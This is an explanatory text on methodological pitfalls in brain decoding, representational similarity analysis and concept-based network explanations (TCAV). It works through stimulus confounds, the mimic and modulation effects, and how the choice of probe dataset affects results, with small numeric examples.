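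Most studies of this dataset divided the recordings at random into training and test data. No recording was in both, but recordings of the same picture were. Suppose one picture shows a banana, and it evokes a distinctive response. A decoder can learn that responses of this kind belong to natural objects, and it will then label other responses to the banana correctly. It need not have learned anything that the banana shares with the other natural objects. Of the 19 publications that Kilgallen and colleagues found, 18 evaluated decoders in this way, including the original study. (The paper's abstract counts 16.)

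To measure the effect, they trained each model once and tested it on two sets of recordings, one from pictures used in training and one from pictures left out of training. They also ran a test in which real decoding was impossible, sorting the 72 pictures into 12 arbitrary groups, each with one picture from every real category, so that the groups had no common property to learn. The table gives the accuracy for four of their 14 models.

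| Model | Real categories, familiar pictures | Real categories, new pictures | Arbitrary groups, familiar pictures | Arbitrary groups, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis, from the original study | 39.8% | 35.4% | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| ADCNN, a convolutional network | 51.3% | 43.3% | 19.5% | 8.5% |
| EEGCT-Slim, a convolutional transformer | 50.2% | 42.8% | 16.6% | 8.2% |
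| k-nearest neighbours, which labels a response like its closest matches | 25.5% | 24.1% | 10.2% | 8.4% |
| Guessing | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

For the real categories, familiar pictures inflated the accuracy of the eight models from published studies by 4.5 to 7.9 percentage points. The decoders could still recognise these categories in new pictures, so the confound exaggerated an effect that exists. For the arbitrary groups, whose pictures have nothing in common, the confound created the effect. Thirteen of the 14 models decoded these groups reliably better than chance with familiar pictures, but none did with new ones. Kilgallen and colleagues point out that the same method could appear to show that people sense a stranger's astrological sign if the experiment used the same photographs of faces for training and testing.

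Inflation grew by 0.26 points for each extra point of a model's accuracy on familiar pictures, so only about three-quarters of an apparent improvement was real. Inflation also varied by category, from 2.0 points for human faces to 7.7 for artificial objects. Categories that were hard to decode from new pictures tended to be inflated the most, so the confound made the categories look more equally decodable than they are. This matters for the original study, which used confusions between categories as distances in an RSA.

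When tested on new pictures, later models still beat the original study's model by 4 to 8 points, so Kilgallen and colleagues go too far when they write that all the progress over the original study appears to vanish without the confound. Their claim is roughly true if one compares the later models' accuracy on new pictures with the 40.7% that the original study reported, but that figure is inflated.

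### What two categories cannot show

In *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex*, Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues (2025) argue that comparing two or a few categories cannot show that a brain region is specialised for faces, though many researchers draw that conclusion. A decoder that works on new pictures of faces and tools shows only that activity differs between the two categories.

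One brain region might respond to things in proportion to how useful they are in dealing with other people or animals, so it responds strongly to faces, somewhat less to hands and dogs, and weakly to hammers. Another might respond strongly to faces and weakly to everything else. If an experiment uses only faces and hammers, a classifier can separate the two categories equally well in both regions, because both respond strongly to faces and weakly to hammers. The difference would appear only with intermediate stimuli, such as hands and dogs.

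Ritchie and colleagues analyzed fMRI responses from three people to pictures of 720 kinds of object. In a face-selective part of the fusiform gyrus, they compared the average responses to nine face concepts and nine object concepts, and found the familiar large gap between the two. But when they ranked all 720 concepts by response, the values fell gradually, with no visible step between faces and the rest. The ten concepts with the strongest responses included animals and body parts.

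The smooth ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because only a few of the 720 concepts are faces, so a separate peak for them would be small, and measurement noise could blur a step. The strong responses to animals and body parts are harder to reconcile with a region for faces alone. Other work with broad stimulus sets supports some form of specialisation. *Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex* uses pictures from the same database and reports robust selectivity for faces, bodies and scenes, along with some previously unknown selectivities. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* reports that models fitted to brain responses developed units that prefer particular categories, even without a built-in hypothesis about categories. Neither finding rules out a graded response, since a region can strongly prefer faces and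 still respond to other things to varying degrees. Ritchie and colleagues do not dispute that the preferences are robust, but they object to inferring a category boundary from them.

### When a narrow set is enough

A small or uniform stimulus set is sometimes the right choice. If a researcher wants to know whether a brain region can distinguish two particular faces, repeating those two many times is the most sensitive design. Someone who wants to decode which of 72 known pictures a person is viewing should train and test a decoder on those same pictures. In other studies, the stimuli are the whole population. Westfall and colleagues give the example of a study of single-digit numbers that uses every digit, so there are no other stimuli to generalise to. Ritchie and colleagues also see a continuing need for controlled experiments, and they value the standard comparisons as a way to locate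 matching regions in different people.

This defence works only if the conclusion is limited to the stimuli tested. It justifies the title about "chair", "house" and "tree", but few researchers want one so narrow. The psychologist Coleman wrote in 1964 that many studies of language would have little scientific point if their conclusions covered only the materials used. The defence would apply to few of the 63 experiments that Westfall and colleagues surveyed, because their designs implied a wider claim.

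### Remedies and their costs

The remedy for the repeated-stimulus confound is to split the data by stimulus instead of by recording. Kilgallen and colleagues recommend leaving out one picture per category, training on all recordings of the remaining pictures, and testing on the ones left out. With 12 pictures per category, 12 rounds test every picture once and keep the categories balanced. However, the model trains on fewer pictures, and each round gives an unstable result because it tests only one picture per category. The decoder may still memorise individual pictures, but this no longer raises its test score. The split also doesn't remove confounds shared by a whole category, such as brightness.

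Random effects for stimuli address a different problem, which is how much a result would change with another sample of stimuli. Westfall and colleagues fitted their model with a slow simulation-based method, and in 2017 no major fMRI package offered it. It also needs more than one stimulus per category and cannot make up for having very few. An alternative is to give every participant a different set of stimuli. The variance due to stimuli is then 4S/(nm), which shrinks as participants are added, and the standard analysis is correct. Only 6 of the 100 surveyed experiments did this. Partly overlapping sets also help. In a study where each of 11 participants saw 60 of 120 pictures, the average z-score fell only from 2.77 to 2.30.

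Researchers disagree about whether using more stimuli has a drawback. Westfall and colleagues say it rarely does, whereas Nili, Walther and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring exemplar discriminability in brain representations*, describe a trade-off, because scanning time is limited and more stimuli mean fewer repetitions of each. Both are right, but about different questions. Suppose each participant has time for 120 trials. Showing 12 pictures ten times each leaves the same noise in the category averages as showing 120 pictures once each, but using 120 pictures reduces the stimulus part of the variance from 4S/12 to 4S/120. The extra pictures therefore have almost no drawback when the goal is to compare categories. However, one trial per picture is far worse than ten for telling two particular pictures apart. Nili and colleagues deal with this by pooling the evidence over all pairs, which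 can show that the pictures are distinguishable on average but gives little information about any single pair.

The scene experiment shows that more varied stimuli can also reduce decoding accuracy to chance, even though people can still recognise most of the pictures. Large sets also take a lot of work to assemble, and Kilgallen and colleagues warn that it is hard to collect many pictures per category without letting brightness, contrast or size vary along with the category.

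## Representational similarity analysis and the choice of stimuli

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances between activations without training a classifier, so it cannot memorise pictures as the EEG decoders did. The choice of stimuli still matters, because two systems that respond to different properties will produce similar distances if those properties vary together in the stimuli.

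### From activations to a score

For each system, the researcher records the distance between the activations for every pair of stimuli in a table called a representational dissimilarity matrix. For n stimuli there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 92 pictures give 4,186 distances. The RSA score is the correlation between the two systems' tables. Because RSA compares only these distances, the two systems can have different numbers of neurons.

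A small invented example shows how the choice of stimuli can determine the score. Each stimulus has a size and a brightness, so (4, 1) means a size of 4 and a brightness of 1. In system 1, the distance between the activations for two stimuli is the straight-line distance between their points. System 2 responds only to the ratio of size to brightness, so its distance is the angle between the two points, measured from (0, 0).

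| Stimulus set | Pair | System 1 (distance) | System 2 (angle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) and (4, 1) | 1.0 | 14° |
| A | (4, 1) and (0, 4) | 5.0 | 76° |
| A | (4, 0) and (0, 4) | 5.7 | 90° |
| B | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.4 | 90° |
| B | (1, 0) and (10, 1) | 9.1 | 6° |
| B | (0, 1) and (10, 1) | 10.0 | 84° |

With set A, both systems rank the three pairs in the same order, so the rank correlation (Spearman's) is +1. With set B, the pairs have the ranks 1, 2 and 3 in system 1 but 3, 1 and 2 in system 2. The differences are −2, 1 and 1, and their squares sum to 6, so the correlation is

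1 − (6 × 6) ÷ (3 × 8) = −0.5

The stimuli in set A are all about equally far from (0, 0), so two of them can be far apart only if they lie in different directions. In set B, (10, 1) is about ten times as far from (0, 0) as (1, 0) but lies in almost the same direction. One researcher would report that the two systems agree perfectly and the other would report that they disagree, although neither system has changed.

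### The mimic effect and the modulation effect

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) name two problems in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. In the mimic effect, two systems that work differently get a high similarity score because of a confound in the stimuli. In the modulation effect, the score for the same two systems rises or falls depending on which stimuli the researcher samples.

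Their first study is a larger version of the example above. It simulates two systems, one whose similarities depend on straight-line distance and one whose similarities depend on angle. It uses two datasets, each with 100 points in two clusters that stand for an animate and an inanimate category. The two systems' similarities correlated strongly when the clusters were "birds" around (1, 8) and "bicycles" around (8, 1), but weakly when they were "dogs" around (1, 1) and "aeroplanes" around (8, 8). The cluster centres are 9.9 apart in both datasets, but the angle between them is 76° in the first and 0° in the second.

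We can work out how strong a confound has to be to produce a mimic effect by returning to stripes and grass. Suppose one network's activation is 1 for images with stripes and 0 otherwise, and another's is 1 for images with grass and 0 otherwise. Each network assigns a distance of 1 to two images that differ in its property and 0 to two that do not. Half of the images are striped and half show grass, which appears in a fraction p of the striped images and q of the others. In a large set, two random images differ in stripes half of the time, in grass half of the time, and in both with probability (1 + (p − q)²)/4. The correlation between the two networks' distances is therefore

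RSA score = (p − q)²

If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the score is 0.64 for two networks that have no property in common. It is also 0.64 if p is 0.1 and q is 0.9, because distances do not indicate which images have the property. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.4, the score is only 0.04. RSA is therefore much less sensitive to weak confounds than TCAV, whose score can jump from 0 to 1 with the slightest imbalance.

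With more than two categories, a confound produces a high score only if each category has its own value of the confounding property and the distances between those values follow the distances between the categories in the other system. Dujmović and colleagues call this a second-order confound. In their example, one system represents how shiny objects are and another represents their shape. Glossy balloons and light bulbs are alike in both respects, and dogs differ from light bulbs in both, so the two systems would produce similar distances for these objects.

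### Matching a brain with one pixel

Dujmović and colleagues tested whether an irrelevant property could reproduce the distances between all 45 pairs of ten categories, which may seem unlikely. They built networks that relied on such a property and measured the networks' scores.

In their second study, they trained the image classifier VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and measured the distances between the categories in its last convolutional layer. They then made a copy of the photographs with one pixel added to each, at the same place for every photograph in a category. A search algorithm chose the ten places so that the distances between them had a rank correlation above 0.9 with the distances between the categories in this network. They also made copies in which the distances between the places were unrelated to the distances between the categories or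 followed them in reverse.

Networks trained on the altered photographs learned to classify by the pixel alone. They classified photographs perfectly when the pixel was present and performed near chance when it was missing. The pixel made no difference to the normal network.

The third study used recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. The macaques had seen 3,200 images in eight categories, such as boats, chairs, faces and fruits. Dujmović and colleagues placed a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels on each image, because the networks could not learn from a single pixel with so few images. They trained the patch networks from scratch to keep them from containing features learned from other photographs.

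The fourth study addresses the obvious objection that no search algorithm would fit a natural confound to a brain's distances. Its brain data came from the human inferior temporal cortex, for 92 images of human and animal faces and bodies and of natural and artificial objects. Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels by hand according to how the categories are related, and reported results for five such arrangements. In one, pixels for inanimate things were near the top of the picture and those for animate things near the bottom, with humans on the left and animals on the right.

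| Compared with | Pixel distances follow the target's distances or the category tree | Pixel places unrelated or random | Pixel distances reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal network | Close to the highest possible score | Much lower | Lowest |
| Macaque cortex | Same as a normal network's score | Lower | Lowest |
| Human cortex | Same as a normal network's score | Lower | Not tested |

"Same" means that a significance test found no difference. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, reports p = 0.38 for the macaques and p = 0.65 for the humans. When the researchers compared all 3,200 images individually instead of averaging by category, the patch networks with matching distances scored even higher than normal networks. These networks also show the modulation effect. When the test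 images lacked the pixels or patches, scores were low in every condition and did not differ reliably between placements.

The human result is the most worrying because a rough category tree was enough, and many properties of natural images probably follow the same tree. Dogs and cats are more like each other in colour, texture and shape than either is like an aeroplane, so a network that used any one of these properties could produce distances like those in the brain.

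However, unlike in ordinary RSA, the macaques and the people saw the original images, while the networks saw images with patches or pixels added. When the networks saw the same images as the animals, their scores were low. The experiments therefore show that a network relying on one irrelevant feature can reproduce a brain's distances, but not that this happens when both systems receive the same images. The macaque and human comparisons also use a normal network's score as the standard, which is easier to reach than the highest score that the noise in the recordings allows. The near-perfect match between networks in the second study is limited because CIFAR-10 photographs vary so much within a category that Dujmović and colleagues tested only the five per category whose activations were closest to the category's average.

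Dujmović and colleagues say their simulations cannot show whether such confounds caused the similarities in published studies. In a later version, presented at a 2024 workshop as *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, they argue that these confounds probably exist in current and past datasets. They also suggest that confounds could explain why networks that score as highly similar to the visual cortex fail to reproduce the results of most psychological experiments on vision.

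Later work on the same macaque recordings supports part of this argument. Malhotra and Bowers (2024) studied how well networks predict the activity of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a measure researchers have used to rank networks as models of object recognition. They found that a good proportion of the score came from the backgrounds of the images rather than the objects. This measure is not RSA, and backgrounds are not a second-order confound like those in the pixel studies. But the networks and the animals saw the same images here, and the score still reflected something other than what it was supposed to measure.

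### Identical function, different distances

The opposite error is also possible, because two systems that do the same job can have different distances. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show this with four neurons that encode a direction on a circle. The neurons' preferred directions are φ, φ + 90°, φ + 180° and φ + 270°. A neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative.

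The offset φ has no effect on what the code can do. For any φ, a later stage can recover the stimulus direction exactly with a linear readout whose weights have rotated to match. Yet the similarity between responses does depend on φ. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth measure it as the dot product of two responses and use test stimuli at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. If φ is 0°, each of these stimuli activates a single neuron, so any two have a similarity of 0. If φ is 45°, each stimulus activates two neurons at 0.71, and neighbouring stimuli have one of these neurons in common, which gives a similarity of 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5. In general,

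similarity of neighbouring test stimuli = sin φ cos φ

which rises from 0 to 0.5 and falls back to 0 as φ goes from 0° to 90°. Opposite stimuli always have a similarity of 0.

Rotating the whole set of responses in activation space leaves every similarity unchanged. Changing φ does not simply rotate the responses, because each neuron's response stops at zero instead of becoming negative. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that the similarities of all possible stimuli stay the same only when the change amounts to a rotation or reflection of the responses.

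They also argue that a finite set of test stimuli could either mask or exaggerate the dependence on the offset. Their own code can illustrate both. With the four stimuli above, an offset of 15° gives neighbours a similarity of 0.25 and an offset of 45° gives them 0.5. In both cases all neighbours are equally similar and opposite stimuli are less similar, so the correlation between the two tables is exactly 1 and an RSA score would hide the change. Test stimuli at 0°, 60° and 120° give a different result:

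| Pair of stimuli | Similarity, φ = 0° | Similarity, φ = 30° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° and 60° | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 60° and 120° | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0° and 120° | 0 | 0 |

The rank correlation is now only 0.5, although the two codes are equally good at encoding direction.

This effect can arise without anyone setting the offset by hand. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth report that ordinary training with stochastic gradient descent, or a penalty on the energy that the code uses, can produce sparse codes that drift over time, so the similarities drift too. They find the same phenomena in networks trained to encode image data, where the symmetry belongs to a latent variable underlying the pixels, such as the angle of a rotated picture.

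The argument holds only if the task has the symmetry. If upright and horizontal have a special meaning, as they might in recognising a rotated image, the offset matters. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth accept that a researcher may sometimes want a measure that responds to it. The four-neuron example is also extreme. If many neurons with equally broad responses covered the circle evenly, each similarity would be close to an average over all preferred directions, and the offset would hardly matter. The problem is more serious for sparse codes, in which few neurons respond to each stimulus.

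### Features that dominate the distances

Distances can also be misleading about which features a network computes. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two statistically independent features of lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned to output both perfectly on new lists.

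Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. The easy feature explained far more, and its share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest. A plot of the two main directions of variation showed two clusters that depended entirely on the easy feature, with almost no sign of the hard one.

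The order of learning explains part of the gap. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. A hard feature can also be computed through several different combinations of its inputs. When they trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance explained by all patterns of the relevant inputs, the gap disappeared. They found similar biases in several kinds of network, including transformers, although some combinations of architecture, training method and task reversed them.

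Lampinen and colleagues report that these biases affect RSA, and a simple example shows why. Suppose a difference in the easy feature adds 9 to the squared distance between two activations, and a difference in the hard feature adds 1. In a large stimulus set where the features are independent and each is present in half of the stimuli, these squared distances correlate at 9/√82 = 0.99 with the distances expected if the network represented only the easy feature, and at 1/√82 = 0.11 with those expected if it represented only the hard one. A researcher could easily conclude that the network ignores the hard feature, even though it outputs that feature with perfect accuracy.

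A second network might have learned the hard feature first and give both features a weight of 1. Its squared distances correlate with those of the first network at 10/√(82 × 2) = 0.78, even though the two networks have the same inputs and outputs. If the researcher uses only stimuli with the same value of the easy feature, all the differences come from the hard feature. The first network's score against the hard-feature hypothesis then rises from 0.11 to 1, and the score between the two networks rises from 0.78 to 1. Holding a dominant feature constant can therefore reveal an effect that a varied set of stimuli hides, if the researcher knows which feature to hold constant.

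### The geometry of decodable information

Defenders of RSA can reply that it was never meant to measure how a system works. Schütt and colleagues, in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, describe it as a generalisation of linear decoding. A linear decoder reads the activations along one direction, whereas the full set of distances between stimuli captures the information available along every direction, once the researcher has transformed the activations so that noise is equal in all directions. If two systems have the same distances, a linear decoder can therefore make the same distinctions between the stimuli in both.

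On this view, the mistake is to infer from the patch networks' score that they recognise boats in the same way as the macaque. The score itself is sound, because a later stage could tell boats from faces using either system's activations. Dujmović and colleagues largely agree, since they criticise the inferences and not RSA itself. They consider RSA useful for comparing a system with distances calculated from an explicit hypothesis, such as brightness, but much less informative when both sets of distances come from complex systems. Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, also argues that RSA leaves open whether such a network explains the mechanism of object recognition.

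A stronger defence holds that a representation is nothing more than its similarities to other representations in the same system, so systems with the same distances represent the world in the same way by definition. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* recounts an objection that the philosophers Fodor and Lepore made to an early form of this idea. They imagined one person who represents a dog as small in size and medium in speed, and another who represents it as small in usefulness and medium in furriness. The dog has the same position in both spaces but a different meaning in each. Even someone who rejects this objection still faces the modulation effect, because whether two systems count as representing the world in the same way may depend on which stimuli are used to measure the distances.

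### Resampling subjects and stimuli together

Schütt and colleagues offer a statistical way to assess whether a result would hold for other stimuli. Like the random stimulus model of Westfall and colleagues, their method treats the stimuli as a sample from a population. Each stimulus contributes to many distances, so the distances are not independent, and the researcher cannot simply calculate a standard error across pairs. They instead use the bootstrap, which draws new samples of stimuli from the existing set with replacement. In each new sample, some stimuli are missing and others appear more than once. The researcher recalculates the score for each sample (ignoring distances between a stimulus and its own copy) and measures how much it varies.

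To generalise to new people as well, the researcher resamples subjects and stimuli at the same time. If this is done naively, it overstates the uncertainty. The true variance of the score has a part from subjects (S), a part from stimuli (C), and a part from measurement noise and the interaction between the two (N). Resampling subjects alone gives S + N, and resampling stimuli alone gives C + N. Resampling both gives S + C + 3N, so it counts the noise three times. Apart from small correction factors, the three results combine to give the right answer:

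2 × (S + N) + 2 × (C + N) − (S + C + 3N) = S + C + N

Suppose S = 1, C = 2 and N = 3. The separate bootstraps then give 4 and 5, the joint bootstrap gives 12, and the formula gives 18 − 12 = 6, which is the true total.

Some models have adjustable parameters, such as feature weights, that researchers fit to the brain data. Schütt and colleagues fit these models on some subjects and stimuli and test them on others, so that a flexible model gains no advantage from fitting the peculiarities of one sample.

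Schütt and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data from neural networks, recordings from mice and human fMRI data. With the real data, they checked whether conclusions from part of a dataset held for the whole. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) points out a gap in this validation. For models without adjustable parameters, Schütt and colleagues showed that RSA could identify the right brain area from realistic data. For flexible models, they mainly checked that the uncertainty estimates were accurate, rather than how often RSA identifies the right network when the data are as noisy as real recordings.

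Joint resampling can detect a score that depends on a few unusual stimuli. If three odd pictures cause a high correlation, the score will drop in samples that leave them out, so the researcher will see a wide range of values. Resampling can also reveal the modulation effect, but only if the original stimuli are varied enough. A researcher who used birds, bicycles, dogs and aeroplanes might find that the score changes with the mixture, but one who used only birds and bicycles would miss this because the resamples would never include other categories.

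Resampling cannot detect a confound that runs through the whole population of stimuli. Suppose grass appears in 90% of all striped images and 10% of all others. The stripe network and the grass network will then have a score of about 0.64 in any large sample, and the resampled scores will cluster around that value. Adding images tightens the cluster, so the researcher becomes more certain of a similarity that comes from the confound. Holding out some of the stimuli for testing does not help, because grass also goes with stripes in those images. The validation on real data could not have revealed this problem, because the whole dataset stood in for the population, and a confound throughout the dataset was present in every part of it.

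Resampling subjects may partly reveal an offset like the one in the ring code, because an offset that differs between animals will make their distances differ and so add to the variance between subjects. Resampling won't reveal a bias towards easy features if every animal or network has the same bias, since this adds no variance between subjects.

To separate a concept from a confound in the population, a researcher has to use stimuli that are rare or absent in that population. Dujmović and colleagues recommend testing systems on a wider range of datasets, manipulating the images to test specific hypotheses, and using "controversial stimuli", which Golan and colleagues designed to make different models give conflicting predictions. This approach works best when the researcher already suspects a particular confound. A natural photograph has so many properties that Dujmović and colleagues know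 of no statistical method that could remove all the unknown ones.

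## The concept examples and what else they have in common

Photographs of dogs also show grass, sofas and owners, and one collection of dog photographs may have far more sofas than another. Researchers can find out how much this affects a CAV by keeping the network the same and changing the photographs.

### One network, two collections of photographs

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explained one network with two probe datasets. The network, trained on the Places365 dataset, sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and cornfields. The probe datasets, ADE20k (19,733 photographs) and Pascal (10,103), both have labels for objects and their parts.

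One method they tried fits a formula that predicts the network's answer from the labelled objects in a photograph. The objects with the largest weights are the explanation. With ADE20k, the explanation for an ice hockey arena was grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, it was plaything and road. For a cornfield, ADE20k gave field, plant, sky and streetlight, while Pascal gave tire, sky, dog, water and signboard. The paper lists the top concepts for ten randomly chosen scenes. For eight of them, the ADE20k and Pascal lists share only one concept, and for the other two they share none.

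An explanation can only include objects that the dataset has labels for, so some of the differences may come from the labels. But the pictures differ too. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal photographs and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones. Pascal's bedroom photographs tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed and little else, whereas ADE20k's show whole rooms.

The labels of single neurons also changed with the dataset. NetDissect labels a neuron with the concept whose area in the images overlaps most with the places where the neuron is active. It labeled neuron 239 "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different labels according to the paper's main text, but 69 did according to its supplement. A neuron can respond to several concepts, so both labels could be right, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found that only 7 of the 69 responded strongly to both.

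Finally, they trained two CAVs for each of 32 concepts, one on each dataset. The CAVs detected their concepts well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. But the two CAVs for the same concept pointed in very different directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was 0.27 for "ceiling", 0.01 for "bag" and −0.02 for "rock". The mean over all 32 concepts is 0.078 in the paper's text and 0.087 in its table, and both values correspond to an angle of about 85°.

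### Different directions and different scores

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the choice of probe dataset profoundly affects explanations. For the CAVs, however, they compared only directions and accuracy, and two very different directions can give the same TCAV score.

Suppose the first number in an activation rises with ceilings, the second with lamps and the third with curtains. Ceilings appear with lamps in the first dataset and with curtains in the second, so the CAVs are (0.28, 0.96, 0) and (0.28, 0, 0.96). Their cosine similarity is 0.28 × 0.28 = 0.08. For a class that depends only on ceilings, with the gradient (1, 0, 0), both CAVs give a sensitivity of 0.28 and so the same score. For a class with the gradient (1, −0.5, 0.5), the sensitivities are −0.20 and 0.76. If every image in the class has this gradient, the first dataset gives a score of 0 and the second a score of 1.

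Ramaswamy and colleagues took their activations from the last layer before the class outputs. Only a linear step follows this layer, so the gradient for a class is the same for every image. Nicolson and colleagues point out that a single CAV's TCAV score is then always 0 or 1. If the gradients of the 365 classes pointed in random directions, two CAVs with a cosine similarity of 0.08 would give opposite scores for about 47% of the classes. But training adjusted the gradients to features that help to recognise scenes, so the two CAVs could agree far more often if they share those features.

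One experiment shows that TCAV scores can agree across different ways of computing a CAV. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues calculated the scores for the concept "dog" in all 1,000 classes of an image classifier, using CAVs from several methods. The scores rose and fell together across the classes, and the methods differed mostly by a small constant shift. With every method, moving towards "dog" raised the output for dog breeds about 70% of the time. But all these CAVs came from the same examples, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the examples change. Testing that would require computing the scores from both ADE20k and Pascal.

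Chance may also explain part of the low similarity. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained on 60% of each dataset, so at the rates above they had about 59 photographs with dogs from ADE20k and 727 from Pascal. Even two samples from the same dataset would give somewhat different CAVs. Comparing CAVs from two halves of ADE20k would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of dataset.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they retrained the network's last step to reproduce its original answers, using only the photographs in the probe dataset. The retrained version matched the original answers for 75.7% of photographs with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal, which suggests that ADE20k is the better choice for this network. Similar photographs help keep the activations typical of what the network normally produces,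 but they also tend to have the same confounds as the training data. If striped animals usually stand on grass in the training photographs, they will probably do so in a similar probe dataset.

### Red triangles

ADE20k and Pascal differ in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference changed a particular CAV. Nicolson and colleagues therefore generated Elements, a dataset of artificial pictures in which they could change one association at a time. Each picture contains four objects, and the researcher controls the colour, brightness, size, shape, texture and position of each. The simple version has three colours, four shapes and three textures. The classes are combinations of these, such as "striped triangles" or "spotted red squares", and one picture can belong to several classes.

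Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on each of three versions of this dataset, which differ only in how often red and triangles appear together. They then compared the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" in each network.

| Version | Rule for the pictures | Similarity of the "red" and "triangle" CAVs |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally likely | No positive similarity |
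| E2 | Only triangles can be red, but triangles can have any colour | Slightly positive |
| E3 | All triangles are red and all red objects are triangles | Almost as high as between two CAVs for "red" |

In E2, the version described earlier, "red" received a high TCAV score for the striped triangle class although the network made no mistakes on pictures of striped triangles. Many of these triangles are green or blue, so the perfect accuracy is good evidence that the network does not need red to recognise them. But it does not show that red has no effect, because E2 has no red circles and the test pictures therefore could not show whether the network would mistake a striped red circle for a striped triangle.

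The high score could have come from the network, the examples, or both. The network may have learned that red objects are triangles, so red itself activates its representation of triangles. Or the network may represent red and triangles separately, but the concept examples for "red" happen to be triangles.

A small calculation shows why the remedy depends on the source. Suppose an activation has one number for red and one for triangles, and the class depends only on the second, so its gradient is (0, 1). In a network that keeps the properties apart, red adds (1, 0) to the activation. In a network that has learned the association, red adds (1, 0.6), even when the object is a circle. In both, a triangle adds (0, 1). The comparison examples contain no red, and a quarter of them show triangles. If the CAV is the difference between the average activations, the class has these sensitivities to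 "red":

| Network | All red examples are triangles | A quarter of the red examples are triangles |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps red and triangles apart | 0.75 | 0 |
| Has learned that red objects are triangles | 1.35 | 0.6 |

If red and triangles are associated only in the examples, balanced examples remove the false effect. If the network has learned the association, balanced examples lower the sensitivity to 0.6, but the TCAV score stays at 1. That score is correct, because making an object red raises this network's output for the class. Changing the score would require retraining the network on pictures in which red and triangles are unrelated.

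The experiment on E2 cannot separate these explanations. Each concept example for "red" shows four red objects with shapes that occur in the dataset, so in E2 they are all triangles, and the examples have the same association between red and triangles as the network. One way to separate the explanations would be to give the E2 network red squares and circles as concept examples. Another would be to give the E1 network, which had no reason to learn the association, concept examples in which every red object is a triangle. The first test would be harder to interpret with E3, because a network that has seen only red triangles may respond unpredictably to a red circle or a blue triangle.

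When the concept examples are photographs, looking at them can sometimes reveal why two CAVs are similar. In a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the CAV for "sidewalk" was most similar to those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Nicolson and colleagues noticed that many of the hedges in the concept examples stood beside a path or a road. Replacing them with hedges in fields and gardens would test whether the similarity falls.

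Entanglement can also be negative. Nicolson and colleagues found that CAVs for different colours in Elements pointed partly away from each other, so "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green". They suggest that the network encodes colours in opposing directions because an object can have only one colour. But the examples would produce the same pattern even if the network had a separate number for each colour. With three colours, the red examples have the average activation (1, 0, 0) and random examples have (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so the CAV for red is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). The CAV for blue has the same form, and the cosine similarity between the two is −0.5. With k equally common colours it is

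cosine similarity = −1/(k − 1)

which gives −0.2 for six colours. Nicolson and colleagues did find weaker negative similarities in the version of Elements with six colours. The calculation assumes CAVs from differences of means, whereas theirs came from classifiers, so it doesn't rule out their explanation. But a negative similarity alone is not evidence that the network treats two concepts as opposites.

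### Stripes on the left

The concept can also appear in the same place in every concept example. When a layer's output is a grid of positions, the flattened activation keeps separate numbers for each position, so the CAV has separate weights for the left and right of the picture. If the stripes in the concept examples are always on the left, the CAV represents stripes on the left.

Suppose a layer has one number for each of two positions, left and right. Each number is 1 if there are stripes at that position and 0 otherwise. The comparison examples have no stripes. If 60% of the concept examples have stripes on the left and 40% have them on the right, the CAV is (0.6, 0.4). If a class's output rises with stripes on the left and falls with stripes on the right, with gradient (1, −1), its sensitivity is 0.2. If the percentages are swapped, the sensitivity is −0.2. The TCAV score therefore changes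 from 1 to 0, even though every concept example still shows stripes.

Nicolson and colleagues detect this with a map of the CAV's weights. They put the CAV back into the shape of the grid and calculate the length of the weight vector at each position. For the position in row i and column j, with D numbers at each position, this spatial norm is

norm(i, j) = √(v(i, j, 1)² + v(i, j, 2)² + … + v(i, j, D)²)

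A position with the weights 0.3 and −0.4 has a norm of 0.5. The average of its weights is only −0.05, which would greatly understate how much the position matters. The sensitivity is a sum over all positions, so a position with a norm near zero contributes almost nothing to it.

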